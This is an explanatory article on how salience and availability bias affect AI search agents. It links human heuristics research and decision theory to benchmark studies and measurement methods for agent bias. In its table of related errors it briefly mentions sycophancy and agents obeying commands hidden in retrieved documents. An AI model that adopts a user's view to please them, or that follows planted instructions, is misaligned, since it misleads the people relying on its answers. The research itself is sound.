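# Salience and availability bias in AI agents that search and retrieve

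## How retrieval-driven agents work, and what availability and salience mean

An AI agent that searches, calls tools and reads documents shows salience and availability bias when it gives the most weight to information that was easiest to reach, arrived last or stood out, even though other information matters more to the decision. Both terms come from psychology, where availability is how easily something comes to a person's mind and salience is how strongly something stands out from its surroundings.

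A retrieval-driven agent is a language model that answers or acts by issuing queries or tool calls and reading the results. On its own, a language model writes from patterns it learned in training. Its training data ends at some date and omits most private or obscure documents, so developers connect it to outside sources. In the simplest arrangement, called retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a document collection for passages that match the user's question and adds the best matches to the model's context. The model then writes its answer from those passages. The context is all the text the model can use when it produces its next output, including instructions, the question, retrieved passages and its own earlier notes.

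Agents can also use tools. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a search query or a page address, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context. The model then continues from the longer text. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) contrasts this with plain retrieval and generation, where the system typically turns the retrieved evidence directly into an answer. A research agent instead keeps a plan, a stock of evidence and some unfinished work, and uses them to choose each new action. Research agents from OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit differ in speed and citation style, but according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), research agents increasingly share the same loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising.

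### One run, from question to advice

Suppose a company asks an agent whether to renew its contract with a supplier. The web has many recent customer reviews of the supplier, nearly all favourable, and almost any search for the supplier's name finds them. It also has one insolvency filing, which is several years old, written in the dry language of a court register, and hard to find. The filing may well matter more to the renewal decision than another twenty reviews would. In decision theory terms, its value of information may be higher.

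Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce a run to three possible actions: search the web, fetch a page, stop. At step t the agent has a history

h_t = (q, o_1 … o_t, a_1 … a_{t−1}),

where q is the question, the o's are everything that has come back so far and the a's are the actions already taken. Apart from what the model learned in training, this history is all it has to go on when it picks the next action.

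The supplier run opens with a search. The agent has to reduce the question to a few words, and a query about customer experience returns different pages from a query about court records. The search engine returns its top k matches in ranked order, each with a title, an address and a snippet (a line or two of text about the page). If k is ten and dozens of review pages match the supplier's name, a filing at rank forty does not appear.

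Next the agent chooses which pages to open, judging each only by its title, address, snippet and place in the list. The full text enters the context only if the agent fetches the page, and often it doesn't. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) sorted the text in agents' contexts by origin and found that search snippets took up 66–85% of it, opened pages 2–16% and the agents' own reasoning 3–25%. These shares don't measure influence, since one opened page can settle a question that a hundred snippets left open, but an agent with such a context has read mostly fragments. Yu and colleagues use the name "surface-level skimming" for the resulting error, in which the agent relies on snippets and, when they lack the fact it needs, rewords the query or gives up instead of opening a page. An agent could easily miss the debts in the insolvency filing this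 way, because the snippet might show only a case number and a company name.

An agent's earlier searches influence its later ones. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million search requests that outside agents had sent to an open search service, and found that on average 54% of the new words in a query already appeared in text the agent had retrieved. Some of that overlap must be chance, because a word can appear in a document without the agent having taken it from there. Repetition in the results is easier to interpret. *ITER* (2026) analysed 26,482 runs of Tongyi-DeepResearch, an agent from Alibaba, with four different search systems that each returned ten documents at a time. All ten were new at the first search, by definition, but the average number of new documents fell to 7.6 at the second search, 6.6 at the third, and 3.9 from the eighth onward.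 The agent reworded its queries, but successive ones stayed close in meaning, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.657 (identical queries would score 1) against 0.237 for random pairs from different runs. An agent researching a supplier that begins with reviews can therefore keep retrieving much the same reviews for several more searches.

A budget often determines when the agent stops searching. The lead agent's prompt in *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) sets a default maximum of six research loops and requires the agent to finish within it. Other designs end the search when there is enough evidence. *Don't Stop Early* (2026) lists premature stopping among three recurring failures of simple multi-agent research systems. Its remedy is to write down, before each research step, what would count as sufficient evidence for that step. This helps in the company's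 case only if the conditions include solvency, because ten good reviews would satisfy a condition that required only "evidence of reliability".

The agent's last step is to write the answer, and even a filing it found and opened can fail to affect what it writes. Yu and colleagues list a related error, in which sources conflict and the agent relies on those it met early or prominently without checking them against each other. They built their list by reading samples of agents' step-by-step records, so it shows that this error occurs but not how often. In the supplier's case, the company might receive accurate sentences about satisfied customers and a recommendation to renew, with no mention of insolvency.

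### The availability heuristic

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, described a similar pattern in people. They proposed that people often judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. They thought it generally reasonable, because common things are usually easier to recall or imagine than rare ones. But it can mislead people when something other than frequency makes examples come to mind easily.

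In their best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appeared more often as the first or the third letter of English words, leaving out words of fewer than three letters. Half the participants saw the two positions in the opposite order. It is easier to think of words that start with K than words with K in third place, so people who judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind should overestimate the number that start with K. Of the 152 participants, 105 chose the first position for most of the letters, and the median estimate for every letter was that it came first twice as often as third. All five are actually more common in third place, and a typical text has about twice as many words with K third as with K first. In a variant of the experiment, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

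The result has held up. FORRT's *Availability*, from an online atlas of replications, lists a successful 2016 replication with about 2,900 participants and an effect of half a standard deviation in the same direction. The availability explanation is less certain. In the word count that Tversky and Kahneman used, only eight consonants appear more often in third place than in first, and all five test letters came from those eight. Someone who knew only that consonants tend to be more common at the start of words would have got all five wrong without recalling any words. *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, a 1998 paper, compared first and second positions in three studies. It found that people's judgments generally followed the real proportions, although they overestimated low frequencies and underestimated high ones, and it presents this as evidence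 against the availability account.

A person who finds K-words easily has a feeling of ease but also has more K-words in mind, and either could drive the judgment. *Ease of Retrieval as Information* (Schwarz, Bless and colleagues, 1990; published as a journal article in 1991) reports an experiment that separated the two. Forty students described either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, or unassertively, and then rated their own assertiveness. Six examples were easy to produce and twelve were hard. Students who described twelve assertive examples rated themselves as less assertive than those who described six, averaging 5.2 rather than 6.3 on a ten-point scale, although more assertive memories should have raised the ratings if only content counted. With unassertive examples, the average rose from 5.2 after six to 6.2 after twelve. People apparently reasoned that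 if examples were so hard to find, they could not be very typical.

The pattern was marginally significant in that first experiment (p < .07), and a second experiment with 158 students replicated it (p < .02). In a third, the effect disappeared when participants could attribute the ease or difficulty to an outside cause, such as background music.

Researchers now dispute how much felt ease matters in general. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, pooled 263 studies and found a medium-sized effect, of which the feeling of ease accounted for about a third to a half. They also found signs that journals had favoured positive results, enough to shrink the estimated effect by up to a third. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021), in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, repeated the assertiveness study with 661 people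 and found no effect. *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a reanalysis on the researcher's blog Replication Index, gave large studies more weight than small ones and put the typical effect close to zero. It also cites a failed replication in a national sample of 1,323 people. The large direct replications deserve more trust than an average over many small studies, so felt ease plausibly influences some judgments, but the evidence doesn't firmly establish it as a general influence.

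### Salience

Psychologists use "salience" to mean the property of standing out from the rest (*Salience in Second Language Acquisition*). Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022) write in *Salience* that a salient thing draws attention automatically, whatever the person's goals at that moment. They name three sources of salience: contrast with the surroundings, like a red jacket among black tuxedos; surprise, as when a price is far from the usual one; and prominence, which covers what is in the centre of view or fresh in memory.

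Their model of choice gives the idea a simple form. An option is worth the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by a weight that reflects how much it matters to the person choosing:

V = Σ π_k a_k,

where a_k is the value of attribute k and π_k its proper weight. When an attribute is salient, its weight in the actual decision rises above π_k, and the weights of attributes that do not stand out fall below theirs. The choice can then go wrong even though the person has every fact in view.

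This last possibility separates salience from availability. The supplier's favourable reviews are highly available, since any search finds them, but none is salient because all fifty look alike. A furious review in capital letters would be salient among them. The insolvency filing is neither very available nor very salient. Pasting it into the agent's context would make it fully available but no more salient. A better search would help an agent that never received the filing, but not one that received it and passed over it.

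The literature does not always separate salience from availability. Bordalo and colleagues define prominence to include being highly available in memory. *How Can We Size Your Core Issue?* describes how political scientists sometimes go further and treat an issue's salience as its accessibility, meaning how easily people recall information about it.

### What carries over to machines

The availability heuristic carries over well to agents. An agent uses a cue that usually goes with importance, such as a high place in the results or frequent repetition, in place of importance itself, and makes errors when the two don't match. The documents it can weigh are also a sample, like the examples a person recalls, and a skewed sample can produce a skewed answer even if the model handles every document correctly. This sampling matters for agents because a search engine, a ranking and a limit of ten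 results do much of the selecting, and engineers can inspect and change all of them. For people, Schwarz and colleagues repeat the psychologist Shelley Taylor's worry that availability would be a rather trivial idea if it meant only judging from such a sample, because people always judge from what comes to mind.

Nobody has identified a counterpart to felt ease in an agent. The context may show that four queries in a row returned nothing useful, and the model may take that into account, but only as it would any other text. The dispute over the assertiveness studies therefore has little bearing on machines. Availability in an agent refers to what reaches it and what sways it, and does not imply any experience. Salience needs similar care because many language models contain a component that engineers call attention, which calculates how strongly each piece of text affects the processing of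 the others. The shared name is not evidence that anything captures a model's attention the way a red jacket captures a guest's.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive bias in a language model as a systematic, reproducible departure from correct answers on tasks where the correct answer can be computed. This definition depends on the model's output, which researchers can observe, and not on whether the model experiences anything. One of the paper's four families of bias covers cases where the form of information distorts a judgment independently of its content. To test for this family, the researchers had models compare pairs of options and checked whether the choice depended on the order of presentation. It did in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B. All three models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so the percentages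 are weak evidence about agents in use today, but the same test can be run on any model.

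## When relying on easily reached information is a mistake

An agent whose choice changes when two options swap places has responded to their order, but it hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Order is sometimes informative, and better information sometimes isn't worth the effort of getting it. To call the agent biased, one has to compare the information it relied on with the information it could have obtained. Decision theorists measure the benefit of additional evidence by its value of information, which is the expected utility of the best choice made after seeing the evidence minus the expected utility of the best choice made without it.

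### What the insolvency filing is worth

Take the company that is deciding whether to renew with its supplier. Suppose renewal pays 100 if the supplier is sound and −300 if it is insolvent, not renewing pays 0, and the chance of insolvency is 0.2. Suppose also that a look at the court register would settle the matter. If the company chooses blind, it should renew, because the expected payoff is

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−300) = 20.

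If it checks the register first, it renews when the supplier is sound and declines when it isn't, which gives

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80.

The check is therefore worth 60. If the payoffs are in money and the company is indifferent to risk, 60 is also the most it should pay. For a risk-averse company, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the gain in expected utility from the most the company should pay.

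Renewing and declining are equally good when the chance of insolvency is 0.25, so evidence matters only if it could move the estimate past that point. A tenth favourable review might lower the estimate from 0.20 to 0.19, but the company would renew either way, so the review is worth 0. The filing would also be worth 0 if it were so old that it raised the estimate only to 0.24, however alarming it looked.

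Decision relevance is narrower than ordinary relevance. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, point out that most rules for ending a document review count how many relevant documents the reviewer has found. They propose asking instead whether the next document will change the decision. A patent examiner who finds one document describing the invention can reject the application, and further documents like it add nothing. Items can also matter together when none matters alone. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), which studies when an agent should stop acquiring tools, shows that if a task needs several tools together, the value of the next one depends on the chance that it completes the set.

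In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out a proof by the statistician I. J. Good that free information never lowers expected utility for an ideal chooser. Let g(k, j) be the contribution to expected utility from taking act j when the evidence turns out to be k. Choosing before seeing the evidence yields max_j Σ_k g(k, j), because one act has to serve for every result. Choosing afterwards yields Σ_k max_j g(k, j), which can't be smaller, because the chooser can pick the best act for each result. In the supplier's case, renewing contributes 80 if the register shows a sound company and −60 if it shows an insolvent one, while declining contributes 0 in both. Choosing without the register therefore has an expected utility of 20, and checking it first raises that to 80.

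The proof assumes that the chooser updates correctly on the evidence and then takes the best act, which language models don't always do. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave models evidence that belonged to a different question. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on science questions fell from 67% with no evidence to 53%, while GPT-4o's accuracy on trivia barely changed. Both models are old, but the result shows how a tenth review that is worth nothing to an ideal reader can make a real reader's choice worse.

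### The argument for calling an agent biased

The charge of bias can now be put as an argument with three premises:

1. A cue, such as rank, date or repetition, changes the agent's answer.
2. In that setting, the cue says nothing about which answer is right.
3. The agent could have had better evidence at a cost worth paying.

All three are open to dispute, but if they hold, the agent used an uninformative feature to answer a question it could have answered properly.

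**The cue changes the answer.** Researchers usually show this with a paired comparison. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) swapped two documents on a page of search results and found that many agents' answers changed. A model can respond differently to identical input, so repeated runs are needed to rule out chance. A harmless tie-break is harder to rule out. An agent that has to recommend one of two equally good hotels loses nothing by picking the one listed first. A changed answer is therefore evidence of bias only when one answer is better than the other, which is a good reason to use tasks with known answers.

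**The cue says nothing about which answer is right.** Kim and colleagues give the formal condition: evidence E is irrelevant to a hypothesis H if

P(H | E, θ) = P(H | θ),

where θ is everything already known. For a cue such as top rank, this means that learning the rank should leave the probability of the answer where it was. What the agent already knows makes a difference here. Rank can be a useful guide to a page the agent hasn't opened and add almost nothing once the agent has read it.

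A defender of the agent could argue that cues such as rank and date usually track quality, so an agent would be foolish to ignore them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains that the psychologist Egon Brunswik used the term "ecological validity" for how much a cue reveals about its target in a particular environment. On this view, a test can create errors by removing the usual link between a cue and quality. Xiao and Yu used fictional documents and chose whether the right or the wrong one came first, so rank carried no information about which was right. An agent that trusts rank will do badly on that test but may do well on the open web.

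Psychologists who study human judgment have the same dispute. Gerd Gigerenzer objected that Kahneman and Tversky's research programme treated every bias as an error, although some biases are well adapted to the environments people live in. Kahneman and Tversky replied that the disagreement was only about terms. Gigerenzer and Sturm (2011), in *How (far) can rationality be naturalized?*, argue that simple rules of thumb can match or exceed the accuracy of methods that use more information and computation.

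Failing a rigged test shows only that an agent depends on a cue. Measuring how often that dependence does harm requires data from ordinary searches. But defending the dependence also requires showing that the cue tracks what the agent is trying to find out. A search engine that ranks pages well for a query about customer experience will put reviews first, and their high rank is not evidence of whether the company is solvent.

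The same goes for what a search fails to find. If b is the chance of insolvency and p is the chance that a search would have shown the filing if there were one, then after an empty search the chance becomes

b(1 − p) / [b(1 − p) + (1 − b)],

which is the updating rule that Fletcher and Stevenson use for patents. Suppose an insolvent supplier always has a filing. A search of the court register that would show it 90% of the time, and shows nothing, lowers the chance of insolvency from 0.20 to about 0.02. A search for reviews that would show it 1% of the time lowers the chance only to 0.198. Ten pages of reviews with no mention of insolvency are thus almost no reassurance, although an agent could easily write as if they were.

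Relying on easily reached information is a mistake only if better evidence was worth the time and money needed to find it. An agent that always looked for something better would never finish. Herbert Simon, who introduced the term bounded rationality, proposed that people often satisfice, meaning that they take the first option that is good enough. The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the alternative with someone betting on a remote digit of π, who in strict theory would have to compute it even if the computation cost more than the prize. By this reasoning, an agent that stops after ten reviews may have stopped at the right time.

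Sometimes it has. If a search would find the supplier's filing with probability p, it is worth 60p, because it prevents a loss of 300 with probability 0.2 × p. At a cost of 5, the search pays only if p is above one in twelve. If the filing is so obscure that p is 0.05, the search is worth 3, and the agent should stop. A company that then loses 300 has been unlucky, and its agent was not biased. (Fletcher and Stevenson's own rule would multiply the 60 by the chance that the next document is decisive, 0.2p, and arrive at 12p. That is too low here, because it counts the chance of insolvency twice.)

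A rough estimate of the probabilities is enough to apply this test. A conclusive check that costs 5 is worth making if the chance of insolvency is anywhere between about 2% and 95%. However, the agent has to look more than one step ahead. Finding the supplier's registration number is worth nothing in itself, but it may let the agent search the court register.

Real agents probably don't weigh trade-offs in this way. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool that the researchers could make fail. Wherever the researchers recorded the agents' judgments, the agents called the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven went on to answer at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one question out of 284 at that point, although it got 114 right when the software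 forced it to answer. The smaller models did answer when told their budget, but they waited until the deadline. When the researchers doubled the budget from eight actions to sixteen, the answers moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth, and success did not improve. Only Claude Sonnet 5 stopped in response to the evidence without being told to, and it did so only partly.

These agents searched collections of only ten paragraphs, and they searched too long, whereas the supplier's agent stopped too soon. But the experiment still undermines the general presumption that an agent stops because further searching isn't worthwhile. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes agents both stopping too early and continuing pointlessly, and *Before Agents Decide* (2026) describes agents' judgment of whether they have adequate evidence as less developed than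 their tools for gathering it.

The effort of searching can excuse an agent that never looked for the filing. Once the agent has opened the filing, using it takes almost no extra effort, so that excuse no longer applies if the agent still recommends renewal on the strength of the reviews.

### Hard cases

An agent makes a mistake when it assumes that a newer document replaces an older one. A blog post from last month may repeat advice that a medical body withdrew from its guideline years ago. When the agent is comparing two guidelines from the same body, and the newer one does replace the older, the date indicates which is in force, so the agent is right to change its answer if the dates are swapped. To find out whether an agent follows the date or the statement of which document replaces which, a tester can change only that statement and leave the dates alone.

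Kim and colleagues found that models stated more confidence when given the more recent, reputable or specific of two versions of the evidence. Their accuracy did not always improve too, so greater confidence in recent evidence does not show that an agent has used the date well.

A top result from a good ranker is a harder case because its rank is informative. Suppose that when the top two results conflict, the top one is right 70% of the time. An agent that can read only one page should open that one. Now suppose it reads both, and the lower page cites a court record of a kind that is five times as likely to turn up if that page is right as if the top one is. The odds in favour of the top result fall from 7:3 to 7:15, a probability of about 32%, and the agent should switch. If it stays with the top result because of its rank, it has made an error even though the rank was informative. The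 premise that the cue is uninformative is therefore stricter than necessary. Uninformative cues give the clearest cases, but an agent can also give an informative cue too much weight.

A vivid report of a rare disaster raises a similar problem. Televised pictures of plane crashes lead people to overestimate the risk of flying, to take the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example. *Bringing Order to the Cognitive Fallacy Zoo* (2018) gives this tendency a formula, in which a person's subjective probability q of an outcome o is proportional to its true probability multiplied by the size of its utility:

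q(o) ∝ p(o) |u(o)|.

In the renewal decision, insolvency gets a weight of 0.2 × 300 = 60 and soundness gets 0.8 × 100 = 80, so the chance of insolvency seems to be 60/140, or 43%. That is well above the 25% threshold, so the company would turn down a contract with an expected value of 20.

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu defend even this tendency in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*. They argue that someone with little time to think should spend a disproportionate share of it on extreme outcomes, because overlooking one can have serious consequences. This is a better reason to examine a possible disaster than to believe it is likely. Checking the register first is an excellent use of the company's time, but putting the chance of insolvency at 43% is wrong. A tester can isolate the effect of vividness by rewriting the report in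 flat language with the same facts. If the agent's estimate falls, the style was influencing it.

### Related errors

Several other failures can produce the same bad recommendation, and they need different remedies. For each one, a single change to the task or check of the record helps tell it apart from the others.

| Error | What happens | Distinguishing test |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it | Keep the documents fixed and change only the number |
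| Confirmation bias | The agent favours evidence for what it already believes | Keep the documents and their order fixed and change only the agent's own starting hypothesis |
| Sycophancy | The agent adopts a view because the user holds it | Keep the view fixed and attribute it to the user, then to a stranger |
| Hallucination | The agent states something that its sources don't support | Look for the claim in everything the agent retrieved |
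| Planted instructions | The agent obeys a command hidden in a document | Delete the command and keep the document's facts and position |

Papers use the term "anchoring" differently. Huang and colleagues use it in its usual sense. In their test, a model first has to say whether a disease's prevalence is above or below 80%, and its later estimate comes out too high. Xiao and Yu use it for the influence of whichever document comes first in a result list, which is a rank effect.

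Confirmation bias and sycophancy are the hardest pair to separate, because a user who suggests an answer gives the agent both a hypothesis to confirm and a reason to please the user. In one of Xiao and Yu's experiments, the user named a wrong answer, added "I'm not sure", and asked the agent to check. Several models became less accurate, and the researchers accept that confirmation bias, trust in the user or sycophancy could each explain the drop. Hypotheses that the agents produced themselves had smaller and less consistent effects. The user's influence might explain this difference, but so might the fact that the agents' own hypotheses differed in content and were sometimes correct.

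Hallucination is easier to distinguish from availability bias, because an agent can show the bias while reporting its sources accurately. The supplier's reviews, for example, really are favourable. Planted instructions can occur alongside availability bias, because a hidden command works only if the agent retrieves the page that contains it. A seller can also exploit the bias without a command, by pushing a flattering page to the top of the results.

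## How the bias is measured

Researchers use a paired comparison to test whether a cue such as rank or date sways an agent. The agent answers the same question twice from the same documents, and only the cue changes.

### Changing one cue at a time

Suppose a tester has n questions, each with one misleading document and one accurate one. Let Z_q be 1 if the agent answers question q wrongly and 0 otherwise. The average effect of putting the misleading document first is

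Δ = (1/n) Σ_q [Z_q(misleading first) − Z_q(accurate first)].

Suppose an agent answers ten questions and is wrong on six when the misleading document comes first and on three when the accurate one does. Then Δ = 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, or 30 percentage points. Suppose also that it is wrong in both orders on two questions and right in both on three, so order made no difference to whether it was right on those five. Of the other five, it is wrong only with the misleading document first on four and only with the accurate document first on one. This again gives (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3.

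If order made no difference, a split at least as uneven as four to one would still occur 37.5% of the time, so a result from ten questions is weak evidence of bias. With 200 questions, the number Xiao and Yu used for each model, the same proportions would give a split of 80 to 20, which would almost never happen by chance.

Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If an agent moves towards the first document on some questions and away from it on as many others, Δ is zero even though order affected many answers. It therefore helps to count how many answers changed and compare that with how many change when the agent repeats the same task unchanged.

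Keeping everything else fixed is hard. In an earlier version of their test, Xiao and Yu inserted a chosen document at the top of the results, but for 125 of 200 questions, the two first pages being compared then contained different documents. When they counted only the questions where both pages contained the same documents, the estimated effect fell for nine of ten models. Their final version swaps two documents already on the page. Testing whether a record of failed searches hinders an agent raises a similar problem, because adding the record also lengthens the context. A fair test compares it with an equally long record of unrelated searches.

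A tempting shortcut is to add a bad document at the top of the results and see how far accuracy falls. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, did this with false articles, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. But the false article was new as well as first. If A stands for accuracy, the fall has two parts:

A(no article) − A(article first) = [A(no article) − A(article fifth)] + [A(article fifth) − A(article first)].

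Only the second bracket measures the effect of rank. If GPT-5 had scored 20% with the article in fifth place, rank would account for about 2 of the 47 points. If it had scored 60%, rank would account for about 42. The content of the articles could well account for much of the difference, since the one Shah and Ozgur print cites an invented study and dismisses the true figure as a misreading. Shah and Ozgur present the influence of top rank as a hypothesis and leave tests at other ranks to later research.

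### Where the decisive evidence was lost

A paired comparison shows that order changed an answer without showing how. The agent may have opened a different page, or it may have read both pages and weighed them differently. To find out, a tester needs a document known to be decisive and a log of what happened to it. The document counts as surfaced if it appeared in the results, as opened if the agent read its full text, and as used if it affected the answer. For the supplier's insolvency filing, the possibilities are:

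| Failure | What the log shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Not surfaced | The filing is in none of the result lists | The queries, the index or the ranking |
| Surfaced, not opened | The filing is in a list, but the agent never fetched it | The snippets, or how the agent chooses pages |
| Opened, not used | The agent read the filing and recommended renewal anyway | How the agent weighs and checks evidence |
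| No answer | The agent had the filing and kept searching until its budget ran out | The stopping rule |

A fix aimed at the wrong stage can make an agent less accurate. When Xiao and Yu told agents to look for evidence against their leading answer, the share of runs in which MiniMax M2.5 opened such evidence rose by 7 percentage points, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

*Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) traces by hand two failures that a better search engine would not have prevented. In one, the results contained three of the four decisive pages, but the agent opened none of them and named the wrong mosque. In the other, the agent opened a section that gave the answer as "red" but replied "white".

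A log records which documents the search surfaced and which ones the agent opened, but not which ones influenced the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) counts evidence as used if it appears in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. This misses documents that influenced the answer without being mentioned, and it includes documents that the agent mentioned and then ignored. A more informative test is to run the task with the evidence in the context and again without it.

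In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) intervened at several stages, using two agents and about 25 questions for each. When they put the decisive page at the top of the first results, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36–46% of runs. Putting the decisive passage straight into the context worked better, raising accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with a neutral passage delivered the same way. With so few questions, however, the interval for Nemotron runs from about 8 to 40. In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron had the passage from the start but still searched until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and returned no answer.

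Agents with similar accuracy can need different improvements. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* compared six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. People have marked which documents contain each answer. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were almost equally accurate, at 69.2% and 68.6%. But in 52% of Kimi's errors, the decisive evidence had appeared in its search results, while in most of DeepSeek's errors it never appeared. DeepSeek would therefore benefit more from better queries, and Kimi from better handling of evidence. However, the study counts a page that Kimi ignored in the results and a page that it read and misunderstood as the same kind of failure.

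The share of failures at each stage also depends on the questions. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) assigned each failed run to the earliest stage at which the error became unrecoverable. A poor initial search direction accounted for about 78% of failures on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, but about 6% on GAIA, a set of more varied assistant tasks.

Diagnosing failed runs is also laborious. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) had four researchers find the critical error in each of 1,243 failed runs, which averaged 73 messages. Its best automated auditor, running on GPT-5.5, located the error close enough to where the researchers did in 58.7% of runs, but got the location, cause and repair all right in only 32.3%. Some of the disagreement may reflect differences of judgment, since only one researcher labelled each run.

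### Whether the agent read a fair sample

Many questions can't be settled by a single document. If sixteen medical studies disagree about a treatment, an agent may read an unrepresentative selection of them. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS) for this situation. CESS uses the documents an agent read to estimate what the candidate pool supports as a whole. The candidate pool is the fixed set of documents the agent could have read.

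Each of the N documents in the pool has a score Y_i, from −1 if it is fully against a claim to +1 if it is fully for it. The target is the plain average:

θ* = (1/N) Σ_i Y_i.

If each document for a claim scores +1 and each document against it scores −1, a pool with four for and six against has an average of (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2, so the evidence leans slightly against the claim. An agent that opens three of the documents for the claim and one against sees an average of (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5.

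CESS corrects this much as a pollster corrects a survey in which some groups answered too often. It starts with a prediction m_i of every document's score, made before the search. The average prediction over the pool, m̄, is a first estimate that covers even the documents the agent never opens. CESS then adjusts it by the prediction errors for the documents that the agent did open:

θ_raw = m̄ + (1/K) Σ_t (Y_t − m_t) / (N p_t s_t).

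The sum is over the rounds the agent completed, and K is the maximum number of rounds. Y_t and m_t are the actual and predicted scores of the document chosen in round t, p_t is the probability of choosing that document at that point, and s_t is the probability that the search lasts until round t. Dividing by p_t gives less weight to documents the agent was likely to choose, and dividing by s_t gives more weight to late rounds to compensate for runs that stopped earlier.

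In the example, suppose the search always lasts four rounds, so every s_t is 1, and the predictions are uninformative, so every m_i is 0. In each round the agent picks each supporting document with probability 3/16 and each opposing one with probability 1/24, and it may pick the same one twice. A supporting document then contributes 1/(10 × 3/16), or about 0.533, and an opposing one contributes −1/(10 × 1/24) = −2.4. For the agent that picked three for and one against, the estimate is

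(3 × 0.533 − 2.4)/4 = −0.2,

which is exactly the pool average.

The exact match is partly luck. With the same probabilities, an agent that picked four supporting documents would get an estimate of +0.53, and one that picked two of each would get −0.93. Over many runs, the estimates average −0.2. In any round, the agent picks document i with probability p_i, and CESS divides that document's prediction error by N p_i. The p_i cancels, so the expected adjustment is the average prediction error over the whole pool. Adding it to the average prediction gives the true average, even if the predictions were poor. The proof requires that the recorded probabilities are correct and that the agent always has some chance of picking every document and of reaching every round.

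Because single estimates vary so much, CESS moves only part of the way from the prediction to the corrected figure:

θ_CESS = m̄ + λ(θ_raw − m̄),

with λ between 0 and 1 and any result beyond ±1 cut back to the limit. Statisticians call this shrinkage. With λ = 0.5, the estimates of −0.2, +0.53 and −0.93 become −0.10, +0.27 and −0.47. They are closer together, but the long-run average is now about −0.1, halfway to the uninformative prediction. Shrinkage therefore works best when the predictions are good.

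If the agent had no chance of reaching some documents, no weighting can recover them, and CESS gives an interval instead. Let ρ be the unreachable share of the pool and θ_+ the average over the rest. The pool average must lie between

(1 − ρ)θ_+ − ρ and (1 − ρ)θ_+ + ρ,

because at the extremes all the unreachable documents are against the claim or all are for it. If the search tool can never return two of the six opposing documents, ρ is 0.2 and θ_+ is 0, so the interval runs from −0.2 to +0.2. Its width is 2ρ, so it soon stops being useful. In one simulation, agents could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average. The intervals contained the true value all 16,000 times, but they covered about 96% of the scale.

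Xiao and colleagues tested CESS on MS2, a benchmark built from systematic reviews of medical research, using 200 questions with 3,169 candidate studies. Two models each searched for four rounds, with the studies in three different orders. The plain average of the studies they read differed from the average of the full pool by 0.174, and the CESS estimate differed by 0.158, or 9.2% less. Putting supporting studies first instead of opposing studies changed the plain average by 0.245 and the CESS estimate by 0.148, or 39.4% less.

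The gains were larger for a public agent, Open Deep Research, which the researchers ran 216 times on 36 debatable claims. For the first two documents the agent selected in each run, CESS reduced the error by 60.1%, from 0.573 to 0.229, and the sensitivity to order by 87.2%, from 0.585 to 0.075. Most of this improvement came from the predictions. The predictions alone, without anything the agent read, had an error of 0.240 and no sensitivity to order. On MS2, the predictions alone had an error of 0.257, worse than the plain average, so the studies that the models read contributed there.

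CESS did not consistently beat simple shrinkage, which moves an estimate towards a fixed prediction without using the selection probabilities. With accuracy held equal, CESS was less sensitive to order in 10 of 28 settings and showed no detectable difference in the other 18. With sensitivity held equal, it was more accurate in 3 and less accurate in 10. CESS also needs a fixed list of documents and a known probability of choosing each one, which are not available on the open web. To test the public agent, the researchers had to replace its search tool with one that selected documents at random with recorded probabilities.

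Even a perfect correction can't measure how much a search policy changed what an agent read. Suppose one ranking leads an agent to documents that average +0.5, and the reverse ranking leads it to documents that average −0.8. The ranking made a difference of 1.3. If CESS works, it corrects both averages to about −0.2, so the difference between them falls to about zero and would wrongly suggest that ranking had no effect.

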